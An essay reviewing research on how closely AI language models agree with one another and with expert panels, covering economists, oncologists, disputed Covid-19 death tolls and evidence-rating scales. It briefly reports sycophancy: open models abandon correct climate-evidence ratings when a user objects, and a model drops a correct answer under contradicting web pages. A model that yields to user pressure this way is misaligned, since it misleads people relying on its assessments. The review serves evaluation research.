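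Within a single quarter, the standard deviation averaged 16.5 points for the CFOs' answers and 12.3 for the model's. The ratio averaged 0.75 over 93 quarters, so the model's answers varied about 25% less than the CFOs'. Pooling all the years would have hidden most of this difference, since the standard deviations over the whole period were 17.6 for the CFOs and 16.2 for the model. The pooled figures are closer partly because the model's average optimism changed more from one quarter to the next.

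Much of the spread that the model reproduced came from the CFOs' own earlier answers. The ratio was 0.90 for CFOs whose earlier answers were in the prompt but 0.26 for first-time respondents, even though the model had their firms' industry, size and location and could search the web. Without earlier answers to draw on, the model gave nearly the same answer for everyone.

The study measured optimism, which has no correct value, and it had one model play many people instead of having many models answer for themselves. It therefore shows how one model loses disagreement, but it doesn't measure how much a panel of different models would lose.

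### Economists

The largest comparison with surveyed economists covers that second case. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 Clark Center questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They compared the answers with 45,983 responses that 179 economists gave between 2011 and 2026.

The models chose the economists' most common answer on 45% to 65% of questions. The economists themselves chose it 52% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models were closer to the panel than the average member was. They were also much closer to one another:

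| Average share of identical answers | Pairs of models | Pairs of economists |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 69% | 39% |
| Questions on which economists disagreed least | 80% | 47% |
| Questions on which economists disagreed most | 61% | 31% |

Some of this gap arises because the models almost never chose "strongly agree", which economists chose 13% of the time, so the models had fewer ways to differ. A rough kappa calculated from the published totals corrects for this and is about 0.46 for the models and 0.16 for the economists, so most of the gap remains. The models also had the advantage of hindsight, because they answered every question with knowledge up to the end of their training, while an economist polled in 2012 could not know what happened next.

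Models whose answers reflected all the evidence well might rightly agree with one another more than economists do, so high agreement among models isn't necessarily a mistake about economics. It is a mistake only if someone treats the spread of the models' answers as an estimate of the spread of economists' views.

Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with experts. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, physicians agreed with one another on 44 hypothetical cases with a kappa of 0.77, and three models agreed with one another at 0.73. But agreement between each model and the physicians' consensus ranged from 0 to 0.32. Ethical cases differ from factual ones, but the same pattern could occur with any question on which models share a tendency that experts lack.

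Gürdal and Torul's results also show whether newer models are converging on the panel:

| Older and newer model | Match with the most common answer | Correlation with the economists' average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58%, 61% | 0.51, 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 61%, 64% | 0.66, 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57%, 59% | 0.58, 0.75 |
| Grok 3, Grok 4.1 | 59%, 45% | 0.68, 0.66 |

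Three of these four families moved closer to the economists' views, mostly by getting better at identifying which statements economists support more strongly. The Claude comparison is less reliable because Haiku is a smaller model than Sonnet. The newer models may be better at economics, or their training data may have included more of the Clark Center's results.

### Remembering the panel

The Clark Center publishes its economists' votes online, so a model can match the panel by recalling the answers. Gürdal and Torul looked for signs of this by comparing a model's error on polls from just before and just after the end of its training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 steps on the five-step scale at that point, which suggests it had relied partly on memory. Claude 3 Haiku's error didn't change measurably. Both models date from 2024, and there were too few later polls to test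 the newer models the same way.

Researchers can also ask a model directly what it remembers. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with a Delphi panel of 77 surgeons, then asked the models for details of the published results. GPT-5.2 gave seven confident numerical answers. One was correct, but the model gave that same figure for an item the researchers had made up, so a correct figure in such a check can be a lucky guess.

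Answers that the models can't have seen are safer to use. The CFOs' individual answers have never been public, and Murray and colleagues published their workshop after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ended. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) used a 2025 conference where 61 to 69 breast cancer specialists voted on each question. They questioned four models before the votes were published.

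The models chose the specialists' most popular option on 54% to 64% of 81 questions, compared with about 30% expected from guessing. They chose it on fewer than half of the questions where the specialists were most divided, and on 75% to 100% of those where the specialists were nearly unanimous. This pattern doesn't prove that the models are worse on contested questions, because any one specialist would also miss the most popular option more often when the vote is split.

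Keeping the panel's votes out of the models' reach doesn't make the models independent of the panel, because the specialists' published trials, reviews and guidelines could have been in the models' training data or search results.

### Who counts as an expert

Whoever chooses the panel can change the result. If the three toxicologists with the highest estimates had declined to take part, the median would have fallen from 31% to 25%, and the models' estimates of the additive's risk would have looked too high.

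In Gürdal and Torul's data, all 15 models matched the American panel more often than the European one, perhaps because their training data covered American economics more. The gap was 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models also agreed slightly more often with Nobel laureates and with economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution than with other economists on the same questions. These differences are small, but a panel drawn only from these groups would overstate how often the models agree with the profession as a whole.

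The choice of panel doesn't always matter. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. A researcher can find out how much the choice matters by comparing the models with several panels.

Several panels can still be wrong together. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, note that professional forecasters of the European economy often all guess too high or all guess too low, and adjust only after conditions have changed. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) explains that, for the same reason, the spread among forecasters understates the uncertainty from future shocks that would affect all their forecasts. Oseledchyk and colleagues mention other possible influences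 on medical panels, including drug companies' marketing and specialists' personal experience with patients.

Experts don't always beat models on questions with known answers. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked three economists and a range of models to predict the direction of effects reported in published studies. When the question came with a misleading result from a related study, the economists were right 23% of the time and the leading companies' models 50%. When the related result was reported correctly, both were right about 70% of the time. These results show why an expert's answer can't serve as the answer key, though ten questions per task are too few to establish whether economists or models are better.

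### A fair picture of a field

A defender of panels can reply that "What do toxicologists think about this additive?" is also a factual question. A good panel comes close to an answer key for that question and is the best standard available, even if the toxicologists are wrong about the additive. Many people who ask a chatbot about a contested subject mainly want to know what specialists think and how much they disagree.

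The reply is right, but it requires a different test. If three models each answer 31%, those answers don't describe the range of opinion among toxicologists. To find out whether the models represent that range fairly, a researcher should ask each one to estimate how specialists' answers are distributed, then compare the estimate with the panel's answers.

Surveys of the general public suggest that models do better when asked for the whole distribution of answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested how well models could reproduce the answers of groups in a large American survey. The error was between 0.011 and 0.023 when models were asked for the distribution, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) likewise found that the distribution a model describes is closer to human opinion than the probabilities behind its own answers, which concentrate on one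 or two options. Models may therefore be able to describe a disagreement that their own answers don't show. It is less clear whether this holds equally well for specialists, since training data probably contains far more about public opinion than about the private doubts of toxicologists.

İyigün and colleagues' study shows how models can learn a field's priorities without learning where its experts disagree. Surgeons had voted on which details researchers should report in studies of spinal surgery. The models ranked the details in roughly the same order as the surgeons, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.71. All three models endorsed every item with at least 85% support except one, but they also all endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons supported. If a later generation endorsed fewer of those 31 items, it would be converging on the surgeons' opinion, though the ranking alone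 might not reveal this.

Models' convergence on a panel's answer is evidence that the answer is true only to the extent that the panel is reliable and the models didn't get the answer from it. Models that diverge from the panel aren't necessarily wrong. On 40 questions in the breast cancer study, at most two of the four models matched the specialists. An oncologist who reviewed those questions found missing or misread evidence on 18, but judged the models' choices defensible on 14 and thought that on the other eight they raised a point that was consistent with the evidence and that the panel had underweighted. This was one reviewer's opinion, and the reviewer knew how the panel had voted.

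A second vote by specialists after new trials could provide a better test. If they moved towards the models on those eight questions but not on the 18, the models' earlier answers would look like good judgment instead of error. The researchers would have to record the models' answers in advance and ask the specialists whether they had consulted a chatbot, because a panel that took its new opinion from the models could not confirm that the models were right.

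## How can models be compared on disputed statistics?

Sources disagree about how many people Covid-19 killed worldwide in 2020 and 2021, just as they do for India. In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic had caused about 14.9 million deaths in those two years, with a range from 13.3 to 16.6 million. WHO's regional office for the Americas, PAHO, published the estimate in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). According to UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19*, this was 9.5 million more than the roughly 5.4 million deaths governments had reported.

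### Why the figures differ

The two figures count different things. Under WHO's definition, a Covid-19 death follows a probable or confirmed case of the disease, with no full recovery in between and no clear unrelated cause such as an injury. Excess deaths are those above the number expected without the pandemic, so they also include deaths it caused indirectly. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) explains that deaths the pandemic prevented, such as road deaths during lockdowns, reduce the total. The excess is negative in a country where the pandemic prevented more deaths than it caused.

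Death counts also differ in coverage. Reported totals leave out people who died of Covid-19 without being tested, and many countries have poor records of why people die. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 61 million people died worldwide in 2023, but WHO received a meaningful cause of death for only about 12 million of them.

Estimates of excess deaths also depend on the method. Suppose a country had 1,000,000 deaths in 2019 and 1,100,000 in 2020. A demographer who expected the 2019 number again would calculate 100,000 excess deaths, while one who expected a 1% rise would calculate 90,000. Where a country lacks death records, WHO's statisticians must also estimate the actual number of deaths. They use patterns from countries with good records and data such as national income and the share of Covid-19 tests that came back positive. WHO acknowledges that these patterns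 may not hold in very different countries.

Two models trained at different times may disagree only because they learned different editions of WHO's estimates. WHO's *The true death toll of COVID-19* (2021) put the 2020 toll at 3 million or more, when governments had reported 1.8 million. WHO published a two-year estimate in 2022, revised it in 2023 and issued new annual figures in 2026. In the 2026 figures, deaths were 6.2% above the expected number in 2020 and 17.9% above it in 2021, when the excess was 10.4 million. These figures imply about 3.6 million excess deaths in 2020 and 14 million over the two years, well within the 2022 range.

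A government can also understate deaths deliberately. India reported 481,000 Covid-19 deaths for the two years, and WHO estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, nearly ten times as many. The South China Morning Post reported that WHO, under pressure from New Delhi, added a note that its estimate was not the Indian government's official one. A shortage of tests, incomplete records and a broader definition would each produce such a gap, so it does not prove that anyone hid deaths. Proving that would require other evidence, such as internal records that contradict the published count.

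### Scoring an answer in parts

Suppose four models answer the question "How many people did Covid-19 kill in 2020 and 2021?"

- Model A: "Governments reported about 5.4 million deaths to WHO, but estimates of excess deaths are much higher."
- Model B: "WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2022, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Governments had reported about 5.4 million Covid-19 deaths."
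- Model C: "About 15 million people died of Covid-19."
- Model D: "Covid-19 killed 15 million people."

A researcher who compares only the main figures will conclude that C and D agree and that A and B disagree. Scoring the answers in parts gives a different picture:

| Part | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | reported deaths | excess deaths | deaths from the disease | deaths from the disease |
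| Source | governments, through WHO | WHO, 2022 | none | none |
| Figure | 5.4 million | 14.9 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| Range | none | 13.3 to 16.6 million | none | none |
| Dispute stated | yes | yes | no | no |

A and B are compatible, since a person could accept both answers. They differ only in which quantity they put first. C and D give the same number, but they also appear to share a mistake. Both seem to have taken an estimate of excess deaths, dropped its range and presented it as a count of people the disease killed.

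The researcher should compare figures only between answers about the same quantity, place and period. Even though nobody knows the true death toll, the researcher can mark two of the parts right or wrong by checking whether WHO published the figure that model B attributes to it and whether the range belongs to that estimate. A missing range is a serious omission for an estimate, but not for model A's count, which is a tally of reports and has no range.

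It is best to report agreement on each part separately, because in a single total, naming a source could offset a wrong figure. Coefficients such as kappa work for the yes/no parts. Separate scores also help to interpret convergence over time. If every older model answered "5.4 million" and every newer one "14.9 million", the models would have switched from one quantity to another rather than corrected an estimate that was too low.

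### Distance and overlap

For answers about the same quantity, a researcher can measure how far apart two figures are without knowing the true one. Ratios are usually more useful than plain differences, because a gap of 100,000 deaths is large for Norway and small for the world:

log distance = |log₁₀(figure 1 ÷ figure 2)|

The distance is 0 for identical figures, 0.3 when one is double the other, and 1 when one is ten times the other. The distance between 5.4 million and 14.9 million is 0.44.

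This measure has several faults. It favours compromises. A model that answered "9 million" would be only 0.22 from both the reported count and WHO's estimate, although it matches neither. Two models that copied the same error would be at a distance of 0. The measure also doesn't account for uncertainty, so 13.5 and 16.5 million count as different even though both lie within WHO's range. And it doesn't work for zero or negative figures, such as some countries' excess deaths.

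If both answers include a range, the researcher can also calculate how much the ranges overlap:

overlap = length shared by both ranges ÷ length covered by at least one

The result is 1 for identical ranges and 0 for ranges that don't touch. These examples are in millions of deaths:

| Range 1 | Range 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3 to 16.6 | 12 to 16 | 0.59 |
| 5 to 20 | 4 to 21 | 0.88 |
| 14.8 to 15.0 | 15.1 to 15.3 | 0 |

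The vaguest pair gets the highest score, while the two precise ranges get 0 even though their midpoints are only 2% apart. A model could raise its overlap with other vague models by widening its range. Publishing each range's width next to the overlap lets readers see this, and the log distance between midpoints shows when two ranges narrowly miss.

Ranges can also mean different things. One model may give the statistical uncertainty of a single estimate, and another the lowest and highest figures it found in several sources. An answer without a range has no width or overlap to compare, so the researcher should count missing ranges separately. Otherwise, the comparison will leave out models C and D, which gave no range.

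### A shared ranking of sources

When a model finds two figures for one quantity, it may repeat the figure from the source that looks more authoritative. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models from four families, all now well behind the leading models. Each model read two tables that described the same fictional subject, such as a person or a building, but differed in one detail. It then had to choose between the two versions. The researchers made up 7,440 such conflicts and presented each in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

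In one experiment, models first received tables without sources, then the same tables attributed to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. The experiment measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Since the details were equally plausible and the models couldn't have read about them in training, any consistent change had to come from the source.

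The models ranked the sources in much the same way. Government agencies came first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Eleven of the 13 models favoured both types of institution over both types of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although the tables gave no way to determine the answer.

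Repetition could reverse the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against social media posts in three ways:

| Social media side | Average shift caused by the change |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media version of the table when it appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. They stayed with the government's version when two users were named above a single copy, so repeating the text mattered far more than the number of people behind the claim. Telling the models to weigh credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better, cutting the effect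 by up to 79% in one small model.

Models that rank sources the same way can agree on a figure whether or not it is right. Suppose ten models look up 20 disputed statistics, find an official figure and an independent estimate for each, and always repeat the official one. They will agree on all 20. If the official figure is the better one in 12 cases, all ten models will be right on those 12 and wrong on the other eight. They would agree just as often if the official figure were better in every case or in none, so their effective number of votes is one. The same could happen if dozens of news sites copied one press release and every model's search returned several of the copies.

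Following official sources may still be a sensible habit. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but note that lobbyists and other interests can capture an institution. Their experiment doesn't show which figure models would choose for India's death toll, because the government and WHO are both institutions. A researcher could test this kind of choice by giving models two invented figures for an unfamiliar country, attributing one to the health ministry and the other to WHO, then swapping the names. If the models still favor the same source after the swap, their ranking of sources explains their agreement better than the figures do.

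### What a good answer does with a conflict

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right answer depends on why the sources conflict. Trained annotators sorted its 458 search queries, each with about nine web results, into five types. The last column of the table applies these types to Covid-19 deaths.

| Type | Queries | Expected answer | Covid-19 example |
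|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | answer directly | two pages that give WHO's 2022 estimate |
| Complementary information | 115 | combine the answers | reported deaths and excess deaths |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | present the views neutrally | two research groups' estimates of excess deaths |
| Outdated information | 62 | prefer the newest | WHO's estimates from 2022 and 2023 |
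| Misinformation | 5 | ignore the false source | a figure that somebody made up |

A real search for the death toll could turn up several of these conflicts at once, but each query in the test has only one label. A good answer to that search might have to separate the two definitions, use the latest version of each figure and describe a disagreement between research groups.

Cattan and colleagues checked what share of each answer's factual sentences the web results supported, whether the answer included the correct fact if there was one, and whether it handled the conflict as expected. A language model did the scoring, and on 100 examples its judgments of how answers handled the conflict matched people's 89% of the time.

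With an ordinary prompt, the models included the correct fact 87% to 92% of the time but handled the conflict as expected only 59% to 68% of the time. Queries involving conflicting opinions and research were the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, handled 36% of these as expected. When it failed, it usually presented only one view or leaned heavily towards one. It handled 73% as expected when it had to identify the type of conflict before answering, and 88% when the researchers told it the correct type. Much of the problem was therefore that the model failed to recognise the dispute.

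Newer models are only slightly better at this. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the classification task on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the correct type 70% of the time, compared with 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 67%.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how often an answer takes one side of a dispute between its sources. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and compares each claim with every source, which may support it, contradict it or be irrelevant. The method produces two scores, both of which are better when lower:

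- The count score is the share of claims that at least one source supports and at least one contradicts.
- The ratio score is the number of contradicting sources divided by the number of supporting and contradicting ones, averaged over all claims.

Suppose three web pages say that Covid-19 killed about 15 million people and two say about 5 million. The claim "Covid-19 killed about 15 million people" counts as conflicted, with a ratio of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, because two of the five pages contradict it. A page counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, so all five could support "Figures for Covid-19 deaths range from 5 to 15 million". That sentence would then get a perfect score, even though it presents two different quantities as estimates of the same one.

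Liu and colleagues had models write 100 short reports from web pages that disagreed. About 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's reports were conflicted, and instructions to hedge and consider every perspective lowered this only to 50%. More detailed instructions, including one to attribute information to its source, raised the share for Qwen3-32B from 54% to 56%. The researchers suspect that the scoring partly explains this, because the program may split "A reports X, while B reports Y" into two claims that each seem one-sided. That would be a serious flaw for disputed statistics, because a good answer should attribute each figure to its source.

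The conflicts the method detects can still help a model correct itself. When Liu and colleagues told four models which of their claims had conflicting sources and let them answer again, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But one model that had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

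### The language of the question

The same model can give a different figure when asked in another language. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), in *Faux Polyglot*, gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus conflicting documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, in two of five languages. The answers relied on the document in the question's language 42% of the time, on a document in another language 30% of the time, and on both only 9% of the time.

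Those models are long out of date, but the problem remains. In October 2026, *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model received an English Wikipedia article and one on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The researchers asked in both languages about a recent fact that appeared only in the non-English article. In a second test, they added a conflicting version of that fact to the English article. About a fifth of the conflicts involved numbers.

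When the English article lacked the fact, the larger commercial models found it about equally often whichever language the question was in. When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's version 56 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English. The researchers then swapped the versions, so that the English article had the original fact and the other article had the altered one. GPT-5.5 gave the English version in 77% of its answers to English questions but only 20% of its answers to questions in the other language.

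Several models could therefore agree closely on one figure in English and on a different figure in Hindi. For India's death toll, this could happen if English pages mostly gave WHO's estimate and Hindi pages the government's count. A study that used only English questions would find strong agreement and miss the second figure. Asking each model in both languages would reveal the difference and show which models contradict themselves.

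None of these experiments compares different models' figures for a real disputed statistic. Schuster and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues, and Ki and colleagues created artificial conflicts. Cattan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used real web pages, but they scored how each answer handled a disagreement, not whether models gave the same number. These effects could be quite different in size on a question like the Indian death toll, especially since models may have learned one of the figures in training and may favour it before they read any source.

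## Can models agree on the state of the evidence instead of the verdict?

Two models might give very different probabilities that microbes once lived on Mars and still agree that present evidence doesn't settle the question. A researcher can measure this agreement by asking each model to label the question's evidential status as settled, leaning one way, disputed or unstudied. The label can be wrong, but it describes the research done so far, so a researcher can often check it years before anyone learns whether microbes lived on Mars.

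### Scales for rating evidence

Scientists who advise governments and doctors already rate evidence in this way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, attaches a confidence level to many statements in its reports, from very low to very high. Its authors choose the level by the amount and quality of the evidence and by how far experts agree. The US National Climate Assessment, a similar government report, uses four levels. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, define them roughly as follows:

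| Confidence | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | strong, from many well-documented sources | high consensus |
| High | moderate, from several fairly consistent sources | medium consensus |
| Medium | suggestive, from a few sources | competing schools of thought |
| Low | inconclusive or inconsistent | disagreement |

Evidence and agreement fall together on this scale, so it has no natural level for a question with plenty of good evidence that experts interpret differently. It also can't distinguish a disputed question from one that hardly anyone has studied, since both could be rated "low".

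In medicine, reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They start evidence from randomised trials at high and evidence from observational studies at low, then lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results.

A single scale can give the same rating to weak evidence for a claim and good evidence against it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) combined several medical sources on one four-level scale. One of them, the US Preventive Services Task Force, grades a service D when it is fairly sure the service brings no overall benefit, and I when there is too little evidence to tell. The paper converted both grades to "very low". Only 19 of the more than 20,000 claims are affected by the D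 grades, but a model that correctly called one of those 19 questions settled would have been scored as wrong.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 718 claims from five specialist-maintained databases, such as the claim that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. It also introduces ProClaim, a system that searches the literature and records the relevant facts before answering "support", "refute" or "uncertain". The correct label is always "support" or "refute", so "uncertain" counts as an abstention and never earns a point. The test can therefore show that a system is too uncertain about settled claims, but it can't give credit for recognising an open question.

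*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) uses a finer set of labels, with models choosing among "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect". These labels distinguish a finding that two treatments work equally well from a lack of data about them.

### Same evidence, different verdicts

Suppose two models start with credences of 0.2 and 0.6 in a claim, and both treat a new result as multiplying the odds by four:

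| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Odds before | 1 to 4 | 3 to 2 |
| Odds after | 1 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Credence after | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The models agree exactly on the strength of the result, but A now rates the claim as equally likely to be true or false, while B rates it as probably true. Three more results of the same strength would raise A to 98.5% and B to 99.7%, making their starting points almost irrelevant. Starting points therefore matter most when evidence is scarce, as it is for many questions without an answer key.

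Models can also agree on the verdict while disagreeing about the evidence. If A had multiplied its odds by six in response to the result and B had left its odds unchanged, both would have ended at 0.60.

A model's credence in a claim also doesn't show whether evidence is missing or conflicting. A model may give a claim 50% because nobody has studied it, or because ten strong studies support it and ten equally strong ones contradict it.

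In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities and update them correctly can't knowingly disagree about a probability, even if they have seen different evidence. "Knowingly" here means that each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The theorem doesn't apply to models A and B because they started from different probabilities, so their disagreement doesn't show that either reasoned badly. Real models learn from overlapping text, which may bring their starting probabilities closer together but doesn't guarantee that they are the same.

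Strong evidence can also support a false claim. Tayebi Arasteh's data include 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. Nearly all have the top grade for the evidence that seemed to support them beforehand. That grade is probably too generous, since doctors sometimes adopt a practice before anyone has tested it well. But where the earlier evidence was strong, two models could have described it correctly and both been wrong about the practice. A status label therefore needs a date, because a later trial can change the state of the evidence.

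### Weighing one experiment at a time

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each new result changes a model's assessment. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training episodes and 6,000 test episodes, drawn equally from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits.

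Each episode begins with a hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The researchers hold back the experiment that tested this directly and show the model up to 16 other results, such as the drug's effect on the same gene in other cells. Some are deliberately irrelevant. The model estimates the probability that the hidden experiment supported the hypothesis. In half of the episodes, the experiment did support it.

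The weight of a result is the change it makes to the model's odds, on a logarithmic scale:

weight = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

The weight of evidence is measured here in decibans. Models A and B both gave their new result a weight of 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 decibans. Since this weight doesn't depend on a model's starting credence, it can show that two models agree on the evidence even when their verdicts differ.

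The table shows each model's average Brier score, where lower is better, and how often the model gave a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 70% |
| Qwen3, answering directly | 0.334 | 66% |
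| Qwen3 after training, answering directly | 0.193 | 77% |
| Qwen3 rebuilt as a classifier | 0.177 | 82% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% |

The frontier models were somewhat able to pick out the likelier hypotheses, but their probabilities were too low overall, so a constant forecast of 50% had a better Brier score. The test's design probably explains part of the underestimation. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and cells need the gene in about 10% of the pairings of gene and cell type. The researchers raised both shares to 50%, so a model that expected most such hypotheses to fail would be realistic about the original data but badly calibrated on the test. Claude Opus 5 beat the constant forecast on genetic variants, where the source is a catalogue of positive findings, with a Brier score of 0.202. But telling models to start from 50% improved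 their calibration only modestly and made their ranking of hypotheses worse, so low starting points can't be the whole explanation.

The weights avoid this problem, and they show that every model overreacted to evidence. If a model's weights are right, the odds that the hypothesis is supported should rise tenfold with a result that the model weighs at 10 decibans. When Qwen3 answered directly, the odds rose by only about 35% with such a result, so its weights were about eight times too large. The frontier models overreacted less. Igoe and colleagues point out that random variation in the stated probabilities makes the overreaction look somewhat worse than it is.

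The same evidence also moved some models more than others. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5's odds on the correct answer had risen by an average factor of 1.4. For Qwen3 answering directly, which had the worst Brier score, the average factor was 2.7.

Biologists had ranked the types of evidence by relevance, and the models differed from this ranking in similar ways. For genetic variants, the biologists considered findings about the same gene and the same trait more relevant than findings about the same variant and a different trait, but every model gave more weight to the latter. The researchers say the models, the ranking or both could be wrong. Models can evidently share tendencies in weighing evidence as well as in giving verdicts.

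Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a reward based on the Brier score of its answers. Its average calibration error fell from 0.310 to 0.032, and its weights came close to the right size. A version rebuilt as a classifier, which outputs a number instead of writing one, made the best forecasts, but its weights were still more than twice as large as they should have been. When the researchers trained classifiers on two areas and tested them on the third, most of the improvement in calibration carried over, but none of the improvement in ranking did. Half the hypotheses in every area were supported, so the classifiers may mainly have learned that proportion.

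The study doesn't report how closely any two models' weights match on the same results. The researchers have published every model's predictions, so others could calculate it.

### Matching official ratings

ClimateX is a dataset of 8,094 sentences from IPCC reports with their confidence ratings. In the test, a model sees a sentence without its rating and has to choose low, medium, high or very high. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used 300 of the sentences:

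| Respondent | Ratings matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36% |
| OpenAI o3 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| Small classifier trained on other ClimateX sentences | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89% |

Lacombe and colleagues conclude from the last row that models mainly lack information. But the model may instead have looked up the answer, since the IPCC's reports are online and print the rating in brackets after each sentence. The small classifier's result also suggests that a sentence's rating can be partly predicted from its wording.

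Of the 17 model setups tested, 16 rated the evidence as stronger on average than the IPCC had, mostly by overrating sentences to which the IPCC had given low or medium ratings. Models that share this tendency will often agree that a poorly supported claim is well supported. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason made it more confident but no more accurate. All of these models are now at least a year old.

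A user's opinion can also change a model's rating. Koneru and colleagues tested 19 small and medium-sized open models on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment. In one condition the user objected to the correct rating, for example by saying that several researchers considered the evidence limited. The table shows how often three of the models matched the official rating:

| Model | No objection | User cites researchers | Same, with the Assessment's full explanation |
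|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 4% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 28% | 50% |

The first column is weak evidence of judgment, because a model that always answered "high" would have matched 54% of the ratings. The last column is also weaker than it looks, because the models missed 41% to 50% of the ratings even though the full explanation includes the authors' account of their confidence, which normally names the rating. Some models matched fewer ratings when given partial evidence. Google's Gemma-3-12B matched 27% when the user cited researchers, 17% when the prompt added the supporting evidence, and 12% when it also included the remaining gaps in research.

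If someone asks several chatbots the same leading question, the chatbots' ratings of the evidence could converge on that person's opinion. A study of whether models agree on the state of the evidence should therefore use neutral prompts.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested models of the same three types with free-text questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. None switched to a "both sides" answer when the user was sceptical. On climate change, Llama stated the scientific consensus more strongly, Qwen softened its tone and Mistral's answers hardly changed. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. The two studies' results may differ because the users in Koneru and colleagues' study told the model which label to choose, while those in Cheon's only expressed doubt.

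Grading clinical claims was even harder. The 22 open models that Tayebi Arasteh tested did no better than chance. But about 96% of the claims report the result of a single trial, and the reference grade comes from an automatic estimate of how carefully that trial was run. A one-sentence result rarely includes that information, so we can't infer much from the study about how well models grade evidence they can read.

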